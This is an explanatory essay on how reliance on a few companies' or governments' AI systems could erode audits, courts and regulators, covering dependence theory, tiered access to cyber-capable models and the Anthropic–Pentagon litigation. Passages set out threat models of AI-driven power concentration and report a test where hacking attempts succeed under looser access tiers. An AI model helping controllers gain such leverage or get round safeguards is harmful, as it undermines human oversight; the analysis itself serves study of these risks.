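# Dependence on a small group's AI systems and its effect on institutional oversight of power

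## Formal checks, informal power and the argument that links them to AI

Modern states divide power so that no one holds it without oversight. Legislatures question ministers, courts strike down unlawful orders, and auditors and inspectors examine the conduct of public bodies and private firms. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that these checks could fail even if no one repeals them. A few people decide who may use the most capable AI systems, on what terms, and how those systems behave. If officials and citizens come to depend heavily on these systems, they may become reluctant to oppose the people who control them. Oversight bodies would then keep their legal powers but lose the will or the means to use them against those people.

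A *controller* here means a person or small group that can make those decisions about a capable AI system, such as the head of a company or government. A *dependant* is an official, institution or user that would be significantly worse off without the system.

### Formal checks and what they need

A formal check is one body's legal power to get information about, question, block or punish the conduct of another. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1998) asked why so many countries with free elections still failed to restrain their presidents. Elections and a free press make rulers answer to citizens, which he called vertical accountability. Horizontal accountability exists where some state agencies have the legal power to act against unlawful conduct by other state agencies and are also "factually willing and able" to do so, through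 measures ranging from routine oversight to criminal sanctions or impeachment.

The words "willing and able" matter most. Many of the countries O'Donnell had in mind had courts and constitutions, some of them very old, but the officials he spoke to over the years took it for granted that informal rules outranked formal ones. They treated the formal rules as obstacles to get around without causing trouble, though they did not strike him as crooks. Presidents who found oversight a nuisance tended to ignore it at first, and in the longer run to eliminate, co-opt or neutralise the agencies responsible for it. O'Donnell admitted that his evidence came largely from conversations. Co-opting or neutralising an agency can leave the law unchanged.

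This account and later writing on accountability suggest that any check needs four things. The first is its own information, since a watchdog that relies only on what the watched party chooses to disclose will not find what that party hides. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* treats information as one of two basic conditions of accountability, along with the ability to sanction. The second is the capacity to use the information, which means staff, skills and tools; O'Donnell wanted audit offices to be highly professional and to have their own resources. The third is freedom from the party it checks, which O'Donnell called de facto autonomy. The fourth is a sanction it can impose without doing itself serious harm. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks accountability into steps: an actor explains its conduct to a forum, a debate may follow, and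 then come judgement and consequences. A forum that would suffer more than the actor from those consequences is likely to stop at the debate.

Company executives signed an accord on AI at the White House on 29 September 2026. James Görgen, a critic of the accord, writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that each company's board is to take charge of the audits, and that no public body is entitled to see the results or punish a breach. If he is right, the accord creates no formal check, because it gives no outside body either information or the power to impose a sanction, though the internal controls may still do some good.

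O'Donnell thought that oversight agencies rarely succeed alone, because an auditor's finding usually comes to nothing unless a court, or a legislature willing to impeach, takes it up. His later essay *Horizontal Accountability* accordingly separates "balance" agencies, the main branches of government that check one another, from "assigned" agencies such as audit offices and ombudsmen, which have a narrower task. His concept covers only state bodies that check other state bodies, so it applies directly to a president who controls an AI system. If the controller runs a company, the relevant checks are regulators, courts and legislative inquiries, and the concept has to be extended to private power, though the four needs still apply reasonably well.

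### Informal power

Informal power is the ability to get one's way without authority from an office or law. For example, a bookkeeper in a small firm may be the only person who understands the payroll software. The managing director can dismiss him, and he cannot give her orders. But if he left in the last week of the month, the firm could not pay its staff, so she lets him choose his holidays first and does not look closely at his expenses. He does not need to threaten anything, and may not even know he has this power.

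In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power in terms that apply to such cases. At a minimum, one person has power over another when the first can get the second to do things he or she would not otherwise do. The first person can do this by changing the second's prospects, options, or beliefs and desires. Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of the other's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). The bookkeeper's power is modest in degree, narrow in scope and confined to one office. A controller of a widely used AI system might rank high on every measure, and could improve a dependant's prospects, reduce their options by withdrawing a tool, or influence their beliefs and desires by tilting the system's advice.

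### Who controls the most capable systems

In late 2026 the developers who train frontier models (the most capable of their day) also set their terms of use. Ajeya Cotra wrote in June 2026, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another in the relevant capabilities. Bill Gates has since complained to *The Economist* about how much power the heads of such companies have gathered. He named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to BolNews' *Bill Gates Warns of AI Power Concentration*.

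The developers need chips and data centres, which even fewer companies control. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Developers have much less control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, but running these models at scale requires the same scarce hardware.

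Governments can command many of these firms, at least on their own territory. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), bases a forecast largely on this fact. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The numbers are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model based on more gut estimates, so they deserve little weight. The reason for the gap is easier to assess, and it weakens any version of the argument that considers only company heads.

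One product release involves an AI developer, a cloud firm and the state. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), dated 30 November, announces access to Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the company's most advanced cybersecurity line, for verified American public-sector security teams. Anthropic decides who qualifies. Amazon hosts the model in GovCloud, its cloud region for government work. US arms-export rules shape the infrastructure, and American citizens operate it.

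### Tiers of access

Access to a frontier model usually comes in degrees. A developer can offer one version to the public and a stronger or less restricted version to customers it selects, giving them *privileged access*. Cybersecurity is the clearest current example, because a model that can find a flaw for a defender to repair can find the same flaw for an attacker. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work, while organisations that pass a review may apply for more access.

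Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the programme's three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, for organisations that protect their own systems and for some researchers. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has authority to test, and is not currently available to individual researchers. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic reserves it for a limited group of organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and reviews each applicant together with the US government.

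Anthropic's own test shows how much an access tier can matter. The company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, and changed only the permissions. With no special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

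The programme also requires data retention so that Anthropic can watch for misuse. Some organisations with a no-retention arrangement are exempt for now, and a planned option will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Retention raises a confidentiality issue for a bank, but for a public body that investigates AI developers, it might also let the developer see what the investigators were doing.

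OpenAI similarly restricts access. Ina Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a limited group of testers would have the full power of the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November to selected customers in its tier for advanced security work, and that every approved customer in that tier would get access over the following weeks. Wen Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes the limit to fear of supercharged cyberattacks, which is a serious concern. Both companies' arrangements show that a controller can grant or withhold, customer by customer, something that public bodies want, though nothing in them suggests a trade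 of access for political favours.

### The argument in five premises

Put as plainly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few people control the most capable AI systems.
2. Officials and users come to depend on those systems, so that they could give them up only at high cost.
3. Dependence gives the controllers leverage over the dependants, and with it their loyalty.
4. Formal checks work only if the people who staff them are independent of the party they check.
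5. So the checks on the controllers weaken, while the law stays the same.

"Loyalty" here describes what a person does, regardless of how they feel. An auditor who drops a finding because she fears losing the AI tool her office relies on has acted loyally in this sense, even if she resents it.

The fifth premise is actually the argument's conclusion, and it follows only if the people who depend on the AI systems include those who staff the checks or those who can put pressure on the staff. If millions of users depend on a chatbot but judges and auditors don't, the users' loss of independence can affect the judges and auditors only indirectly, such as through elections or budgets.

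People disagree about whether control of AI is in few hands and will stay there. Cotra found ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable in mid-2026, and it is hard to coerce a customer who can change supplier. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, considers the danger pressing but lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI capabilities may level off. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may prove weak, so that no developer keeps a large lead. Electorates, media and others who hold power now will try hard to keep it. Even if much of this is right, control could still be in few hands, because several rival controllers are still only a few people. Those rivals may also share an interest in light oversight, in which case changing supplier would not help a regulator much.

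Dependence is also disputed. Max von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, agrees that people can switch between language models fairly easily, but thinks AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, will be much harder to leave. An agent learns its user's preferences in detail and works through their bank, calendar and email accounts. Von Thun writes mainly about consumers and market power, so applying his argument to a ministry or a court is an inference. There is some evidence of what an organisation might lose by giving up an AI system. The consultancy Booz Allen told Anthropic that one analyst using an earlier Mythos model reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, work that would have taken a larger team several months. This is a customer's estimate on the seller's website, but even a much smaller saving would be hard to give up.

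Cotra suggests that if AI makes fraud subtler and faster, auditors may increasingly need AI to detect it. If the only adequate supplier is a company that an audit office scrutinizes, the office can gain that capacity only by giving up some of its freedom.

A different reason to doubt that dependence leads to loyalty is that both sides can have leverage. A company that supplies a government also needs that government's permission, business and courts. Dependants who feel the pressure may look for another supplier or pass a law requiring one. How often they submit instead is an empirical question that can't be settled from the market shares or access tiers.

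Most writers on accountability would agree that a check needs independence, but some deny that more independence always makes a check better. O'Donnell noted that Brazil's judiciary had won great autonomy from the other branches with no visible improvement in its generally poor performance. Javier Couso (2017), in *On ‘Horizontal’ and ‘Vertical’ Accountability in Present-Day Latin America*, warned that some countries in the region might be relying too heavily on courts, at the expense of accountability to voters. Neither point shows that a check can work when its staff have come to depend on the party they oversee. O'Donnell's remark about networks of agencies offers more hope, since a dependent inspectorate might matter less if an independent court could hear complaints. But agencies in a network also rely on each other, so a sound inspectorate achieves little if the court that must act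 on its findings has been compromised.

### Coups, lobbying and drift

AI might make coups easier, for example if military systems obeyed one official instead of the law. In the argument from dependence, however, no group seizes the state, office-holders keep their offices and elections go ahead. An invented story from 80,000 Hours comes close to this scenario. In it, a company supplies a government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block the company's merger with a rival, economic models produced for the council predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows how a legal power to block a merger could remain in force and go unused.

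A legislator who refuses an ordinary lobbyist may lose a donation but can still do her job, while one who refuses a controller may lose the AI systems she needs to do it. The distinction is not sharp. 80,000 Hours imagines powerful actors who offer members of Congress both money and superhuman AI assistance with re-election. The money is familiar lobbying or bribery, but the assistance creates dependence once a member cannot win without it. Either could lead to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the party it oversees.

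Human influence might also shrink without anyone intending it. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work no longer funded it. The argument from dependence, by contrast, requires someone who holds leverage and could use it differently, so Lazar's account of power as a relation between agents suits it. The controller need not have planned to gain that leverage, and may discover it only after acquiring dependants by selling a good product.

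Any of these processes, carried far enough, might produce what Stead and Hobbs call extreme AI-driven power concentration. By their definition, AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Most of what the five premises describe, such as an audit office going easy on its software supplier, would fall well short of that threshold.

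Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among the ways power becomes entrenched, alongside mechanisms such as replacing the officials and executives whose cooperation a leader used to need. In their framework, dependency helps keep power where it has already gathered, whereas the five-premise argument treats it as a means of gathering power in the first place. Stead and Hobbs say a society could become dependent either because advanced AI becomes essential to its functioning or because the alternatives disappear. These two causes correspond closely to the strength of a need and the lack of other ways to meet it, the two quantities on which the sociologist Richard Emerson based his theory of dependence.

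## When reliance on a system becomes dependence on its owner

A council whose staff use an AI model to write up minutes could go back to taking notes within a week. But if a council has cut half its benefits staff because a model now sorts the claims, it would have to leave claimants unpaid if it stopped using the model. Both councils *rely* on AI, meaning they use it regularly, but only the second *depends* on it, meaning it could not stop without losing a lot. A council's *exit cost* is everything it would lose if it left the supplier or the supplier cut it off, including the time needed to find a replacement.

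### Emerson's theory of power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, located power in the relation between two actors, who may be people or groups, and criticized sociologists for treating it as something a person has. Someone may dominate one neighbour and give way to another, so calling X powerful means little without saying over whom. Emerson derived power from dependence. A's dependence on B increases with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and decreases with how easily A can reach those goals without B. Alternatives reduce dependence less when they are burdensome. A worker with other job offers depends less on her employer, but only a little less if every offer means a long commute.

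Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and he equated it with B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). Likewise, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba. He treated the way need and alternatives combine to determine dependence as an empirical question, so the equations show which way power moves but don't measure it.

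Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A asks B to do something B does not want to do, so a supplier that has never made an unwelcome demand may still have a great deal of it. It also extends beyond the matter that gave rise to it. In Emerson's example, a person depends on someone for love and respect, and is then drawn into crime by them. Likewise, an agency that needs a company to process its claims might go easy on the company in an unrelated data-protection inquiry.

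Two parties that depend equally on each other may each still have profound control over the other. A finance ministry and its main AI supplier, for example, might each be able to do the other serious damage. Neither would dominate, but officials might still avoid confronting the company, which is enough to weaken a formal check.

Emerson illustrated how an imbalance can develop using the example of two children who have only each other to play with. If a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, the child who now has two playmates will slowly come to dominate the one who still has only one, even if none of the three understands why. Similarly, an AI company that wins many new customers needs each old one less, so an agency's position can get worse while its contract stays the same.

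The weaker party, B, can restore the balance in four ways, which Emerson called balancing operations:

1. **Withdrawal.** B comes to care less about what A controls. An agency might decide that it can live with slower casework.
2. **New sources.** B finds other ways to get what A provides, such as a second supplier.
3. **Status.** B gives A more reason to value the relationship, through money, honours or prestige. Emerson observed that prestige is cheap to give and that many people value it highly.
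4. **Coalition.** B joins with others who depend on A, so that A can no longer play them off against each other. Several agencies might negotiate one contract together.

Giving a supplier's leader status is a doubtful way for a public body to reduce its dependence. A ministry that offers the head of its AI supplier a seat on an advisory council may gain some leverage over him, but it also gives him a new way to influence policy.

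Emerson thought that unequal relations were unstable, because the weaker party tries one of these operations when the stronger party uses its advantage. But he also described an easier response, which he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less, much as children come to accept their parents' rules. An inspector might persuade herself that the finding she dropped was never very serious, but the imbalance would remain and she would still be exposed to the next demand.

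Emerson treats authority as power within limits that a coalition enforces, which helps to explain when formal checks hold. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Laws and contracts that limit an AI supplier also need a coalition to enforce them, and it may not form if the courts, ministries and inspectorates that would have to join it all depend on that supplier.

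### What a withdrawal would cost

A hypothetical example shows how much disruption losing an AI supplier can cause. A benefits agency decides 100,000 cases a month with 200 clerks and one supplier's AI system. Working by hand, each clerk can decide 125 cases a month. If the supplier withdraws, the agency can decide only 25,000 cases a month, and 75,000 go undecided. If replacing the system takes three months, the backlog reaches 225,000. The agency would need 800 clerks to decide every case by hand, four times as many as it has.

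The damage would last much longer than three months. Once the new system was running, the agency could again decide 100,000 cases a month, but 100,000 new ones would arrive each month. With 10% extra capacity, it would decide 10,000 old cases a month and need almost two years to clear the backlog.

Now suppose that two suppliers each handle half the cases, and that either could take over all of them within a month. If one withdraws, half the clerks use the other supplier's system to decide 50,000 cases. The other 100 clerks work by hand and decide 12,500, which leaves a backlog of 37,500. The backlog would be smaller if the remaining system could handle its half without any clerks, because all 200 could then work by hand. But if both suppliers rent computing power from the same cloud company and that company cuts them off, the agency loses both systems at once, just as it would if it had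 relied on a single supplier.

| What happens | Undone cases per month | Months to restore full service | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only supplier withdraws | 75,000 | 3 | 225,000 |
| One of two suppliers withdraws; half the clerks work by hand | 37,500 | 1 | 37,500 |
| One of two suppliers withdraws; all the clerks work by hand | 25,000 | 1 | 25,000 |
| Two suppliers share a cloud, and both stop | 75,000 | 3 | 225,000 |

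These figures assume that the clerks still know how to decide cases by hand. If they are out of practice and manage only 75 each, losing a sole supplier leaves a backlog of 255,000 cases.

The risk of a withdrawal can influence the head of the agency even if she doesn't expect one. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the company would pull out over a hostile report. With one supplier, the expected backlog is 4,500 cases, which might be enough to make her tone down a paragraph. With two suppliers, it is 750. Her 2% estimate may be too high, though, because a supplier that abandoned benefit claimants over a critical report would alarm its other customers.

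The arithmetic is the same if the president's own office supplies the AI system for the whole government, but the president may then be able to forbid the agency to buy a second system.

### Crozier's maintenance workers

Dependence can also give people power over those who outrank them. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the French sociologist Michel Crozier's 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, draws on his research in France's state tobacco monopoly, which he called the Industrial Monopoly. Rules there covered almost everything, including each person's tasks, and seniority determined who got which job, even among executives. Workers rarely moved between the six staff categories. Supervisors could neither reward nor punish their subordinates, so they had little power over them. Even shop-floor problems went up to the director and assistant director, who had no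 first-hand knowledge of them. Crozier argued that in such a system, power develops around whatever the rules leave unpredictable.

In the tobacco factories, machines broke down unpredictably. Nobody knew when one would stop or for how long, and no rule could fix this. Production workers suffered from the stoppages but were not allowed to tinker with the machines. Their supervisors did not understand the machines well enough to judge whether a repair was necessary or taking too long. Only the maintenance workers could restart production, and they took care to keep it that way. They taught newcomers by example and explained nothing to outsiders, and the plans and written instructions for the machines had disappeared from the factories. Production workers resented the maintenance workers but seldom dared to criticise them openly. The managers kept their rank and all their formal powers but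 could do little about the maintenance workers.

An agency that uses AI could find itself in a similar position. Its managers may notice that a model has begun to make worse decisions but be unable to say why, because the people who could find out work for the company that trained it. If the company keeps the model's weights secret, the managers are about as badly off as factory directors without plans. Crozier's case also suggests that standardising more of an agency's work can make matters worse, because its remaining problems then depend more on the few people who can fix the system.

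The case differs from AI supply in other ways. The maintenance workers could delay a repair but could not take the machines away, whereas an AI company can shut off a model remotely. The workers spent their careers in the factories and lived on the wages, while a large AI company may lose little if one agency ends its contract. But the workers had no competitors, because the rules on jobs and seniority made it hard for managers to bring in other mechanics, and an agency can usually invite other bids. The workers also mattered because the machines kept failing, while an AI supplier gains most when its system works so well, for so long, that the customer's staff forget how to manage without it.

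Crozier admitted that his data were specifically French. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned his idea into a general theory of why some departments have more power than others. They traced power to the division of labour. A department becomes powerful when three conditions combine: it copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other departments, its work is central to theirs, and it is hard to replace. Facing uncertainty gives a department no power unless it copes with that uncertainty for others.

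A company whose model drafts an agency's press releases hardly meets any of these conditions, but one whose model flags suspicious payments for a financial regulator may meet all of them. Investigators no longer have to guess where to look, all their later work builds on the flags, and they may have no other way to search millions of payments.

The evidence for strategic contingencies theory is fairly good but narrow. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled that the team got clear results when they tested it first in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which all had the same easily understood departments. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found only partial support for a modified version among 54 administrators at five universities. All these studies looked at departments within an organisation. An outside supplier, unlike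 a department, can leave, so the theory may well understate the supplier's power.

### Power that nobody uses

Many suppliers will never threaten anyone, but philosophers in the republican tradition still object to dependence on them. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if that other person never does. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only for as long as the master allows it. Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them, meaning power that no effective rules constrain. Lovett understands dependence in terms of how hard it is to leave the relationship, so his account fits well with Emerson's.

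Lazar also objects on grounds of equality that one-way power leaves two people on an unequal footing, however well the stronger treats the weaker. Good intentions may not last either, and he mentions Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 as a sign of how easily a platform's aims can change with its owner.

Lazar also describes a case in which public authorities depended on companies that apparently meant well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, smartphone apps could help trace the contacts of infected people, and they seemed likely to work best alongside human contact tracers. But the apps ran properly on Apple and Android phones only if they used a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not send information to the human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but objects that they made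 a decision that belonged to the public health authorities.

Critics reply that unused power does no harm. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, for instance, hold that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so the mere possibility of interference does not reduce it. If a supplier were certain never to exploit its position, an agency would be foolish to give up a good system because of what the supplier could do in theory.

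The critics' test is better for judging oversight, because a check fails only if somebody behaves differently. But people can behave differently without being threatened. An auditor can't be certain of a supplier's intentions, and when 225,000 cases are at stake, a small doubt may be enough to make her careful. She might soften a finding that the supplier would have accepted without complaint. The supplier's power would then have affected her report without ever being used. If her report is the same as it would have been without the dependence, the check has worked, though a republican can still say that her office is subject to domination.

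### Indispensable but powerless

Max Weber, whose work on bureaucracy Crozier was answering, doubted that officials must be powerful just because a modern state cannot do without them. He argued in *Economy and Society* that if being indispensable were enough to give people power, slaves should have held it wherever the economy ran on slave labour.

Emerson's version of the argument from dependence can meet this objection, though it is a good one against a crude version. Slave owners as a class needed slaves, but an owner could usually replace any one slave. Owners also used violence to stop slaves from refusing to work, escaping or forming a coalition, and slaves depended on their owners for food and often for their lives. So being needed gives power only to those who can withhold what others need and survive the response.

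An AI company can probably do both when its customer is a local council, but it may be able to do neither for long when the customer is its own national government, which can command it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested how far a company can resist its government. Weber's objection therefore partly answers the fear of company heads, but it is much weaker if the controller is a head of government, who may command both the police and the AI system that an audit office needs.

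### How good the alternatives are

On Emerson's theory, a customer with good alternatives has little to fear, and AI companies' customers have several. Cotra found that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable, and in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. A company cannot take back an open-weight model that an agency has downloaded and runs on its own machines. A model four months behind would probably handle routine benefit claims just as well, but a security team might find the lag much harder to accept if its attackers had the newest models.

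The lag is a poor guide to how hard it would be to leave a provider, however, because an agency would have to replace more than the model. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* that customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider's products, so changing provider may involve substantial technical and organisational costs. His article reviews other people's work and does not measure switching costs, but the mechanism is plausible. He also warns that models from different companies may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects an agency only if their systems can fail separately.

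Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others involved with AI in UK public services for *Fault Lines* (2026). One interviewee said that the very few specialist firms supplying local authorities innovate little and want to add their own AI to their products and charge for it. Another said councils were to some extent "at the mercy of vendors". They could ask for changes, but had no guarantee that the vendor would make them in good time.

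Lyu and colleagues also cite a tracker of public-sector AI procurement by the data company Tussell. It lists Microsoft contracts worth over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier. The tracker covers the whole UK public sector, so it does not show how concentrated the council market is.

Councils also lack the staff to make use of alternatives. One interviewee, citing government figures, said that only 2% of the local public-sector workforce had a background in digital data or technology, compared with 6% across the public sector. A council with so few specialists would struggle to run an open-weight model safely, even if the model were as good as any on the market.

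This is stronger evidence that councils had poor alternatives than that they had great need, and Emerson's definition requires both. Councils mainly used AI to take minutes, handle enquiries and draft documents. Several interviewees valued the time it saved, but one said the return on investment was "really hard to prove", and another did not want AI to decide benefit payments at all. A council that cannot show what a tool saves could probably give it up without disaster. Some councils had built their own tools for particular children's needs, and an interviewee reported that authorities working with universities were making faster progress. The findings, which Lyu and colleagues call illustrative, suggest that in mid-2025 councils had a weak bargaining position but were still far from the situation of the invented benefits agency.

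That could change without anyone deciding it should. Interviewees said that council staff were already using ChatGPT secretly, sometimes with sensitive case notes, so managers may not know how much of the work relies on it. An agency that doesn't replace retiring clerks because its AI system is working well makes the system a little harder to leave each year, and may not find out how hard leaving has become until it has a reason to.

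Some of the interviewees favoured a nationally owned "sovereign AI" as a way out of this dependence. A council that adopted it would shift some of its dependence from Microsoft to ministers. Other interviewees feared that such a system would be politically biased, or that the state would use it to watch people.

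## Governments and AI companies: who can withhold what from whom

One way to compare companies and governments as controllers is by what each can withhold from the other. *Leverage* here means a credible threat to withhold something the other side needs. The threat can be unspoken, but the other side must think it could be carried out.

An AI company can threaten to withhold its next model or forbid some uses of its current one, while a government can threaten to withhold contracts and permits or to order others to stop buying from the company. Suppose the dependent party would lose L if a threat were carried out, thinks this has probability p, and would lose C by giving way. Giving way makes sense only if pL is greater than C. L is large when the dependent party would find it hard to switch away, but p may be small if carrying out the threat would also hurt the party making it, and C may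 be very large if the demand concerns something the dependent party cares about deeply. A customer can therefore depend heavily on a supplier and still refuse to give way.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of this case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than the commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

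In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. Pentagon officials replied, in effect, that the law already limited what they could do and that a supplier should not add its own limits.

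Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had other vendors, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later took the inconsistency between treating Claude as a danger and treating it as a necessity as a sign that the security concern was not genuine, though a negotiator might well make both threats simply because either would hurt the company.

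Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

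The break was never complete. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. After Anthropic announced its cybersecurity model, Mythos, in April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. Goodwin and Salem, in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (2026), describe a wider softening that allowed federal use of Anthropic's products to continue. The courts contributed to this, since Lin had suspended the measures before her on 26 March.

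The Pentagon still defends labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael repeated the label on television on 20 November and said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". The same article cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks broke down.

### Two courts, two answers

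Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The statute before Judge Lin defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, she ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The ruling permanently blocked the designation but, as MeriTalk notes, left the Pentagon free to choose a different vendor by lawful means.

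The second statute is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this statute by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

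The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems, or see what officials typed into it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the contract's ban on two uses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim about tampering after deployment, but the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A customer with its own running copy is safe from a sudden shutdown, but the supplier still has leverage because the customer needs its cooperation to get the next model.

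Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its procurement, but the much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remains blocked. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill in Congress contained language to stop officials from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

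### Why Claude was hard to remove

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. But Claude was also built into other companies' products. Goodwin and Salem note that Palantir had included it in platforms used in connection with operations involving Iran, that Microsoft had integrated it into its Copilot assistant, and that Amazon offered it through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. An agency might therefore depend on Anthropic without having signed a contract with it. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors' workflows had been "thrown into disarray" and that some companies would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

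Some of these layers gave Anthropic more leverage than others. Bedrock carries models from several developers, so an agency could keep Bedrock and stop using Claude. Replacing the model inside a Palantir system that officers use during a war is presumably much harder, because someone has to test that the whole system still works.

Goodwin and Salem add that nobody can reliably tell which government software was written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes it very difficult to prove that Anthropic's work is gone. But finished code keeps running without Claude, so it gives Anthropic little to withhold. Their conclusion that a single company can "destabilize" critical functions of government therefore overstates what Anthropic could do on any given day. It is more plausible over a year or two, as old models fall behind.

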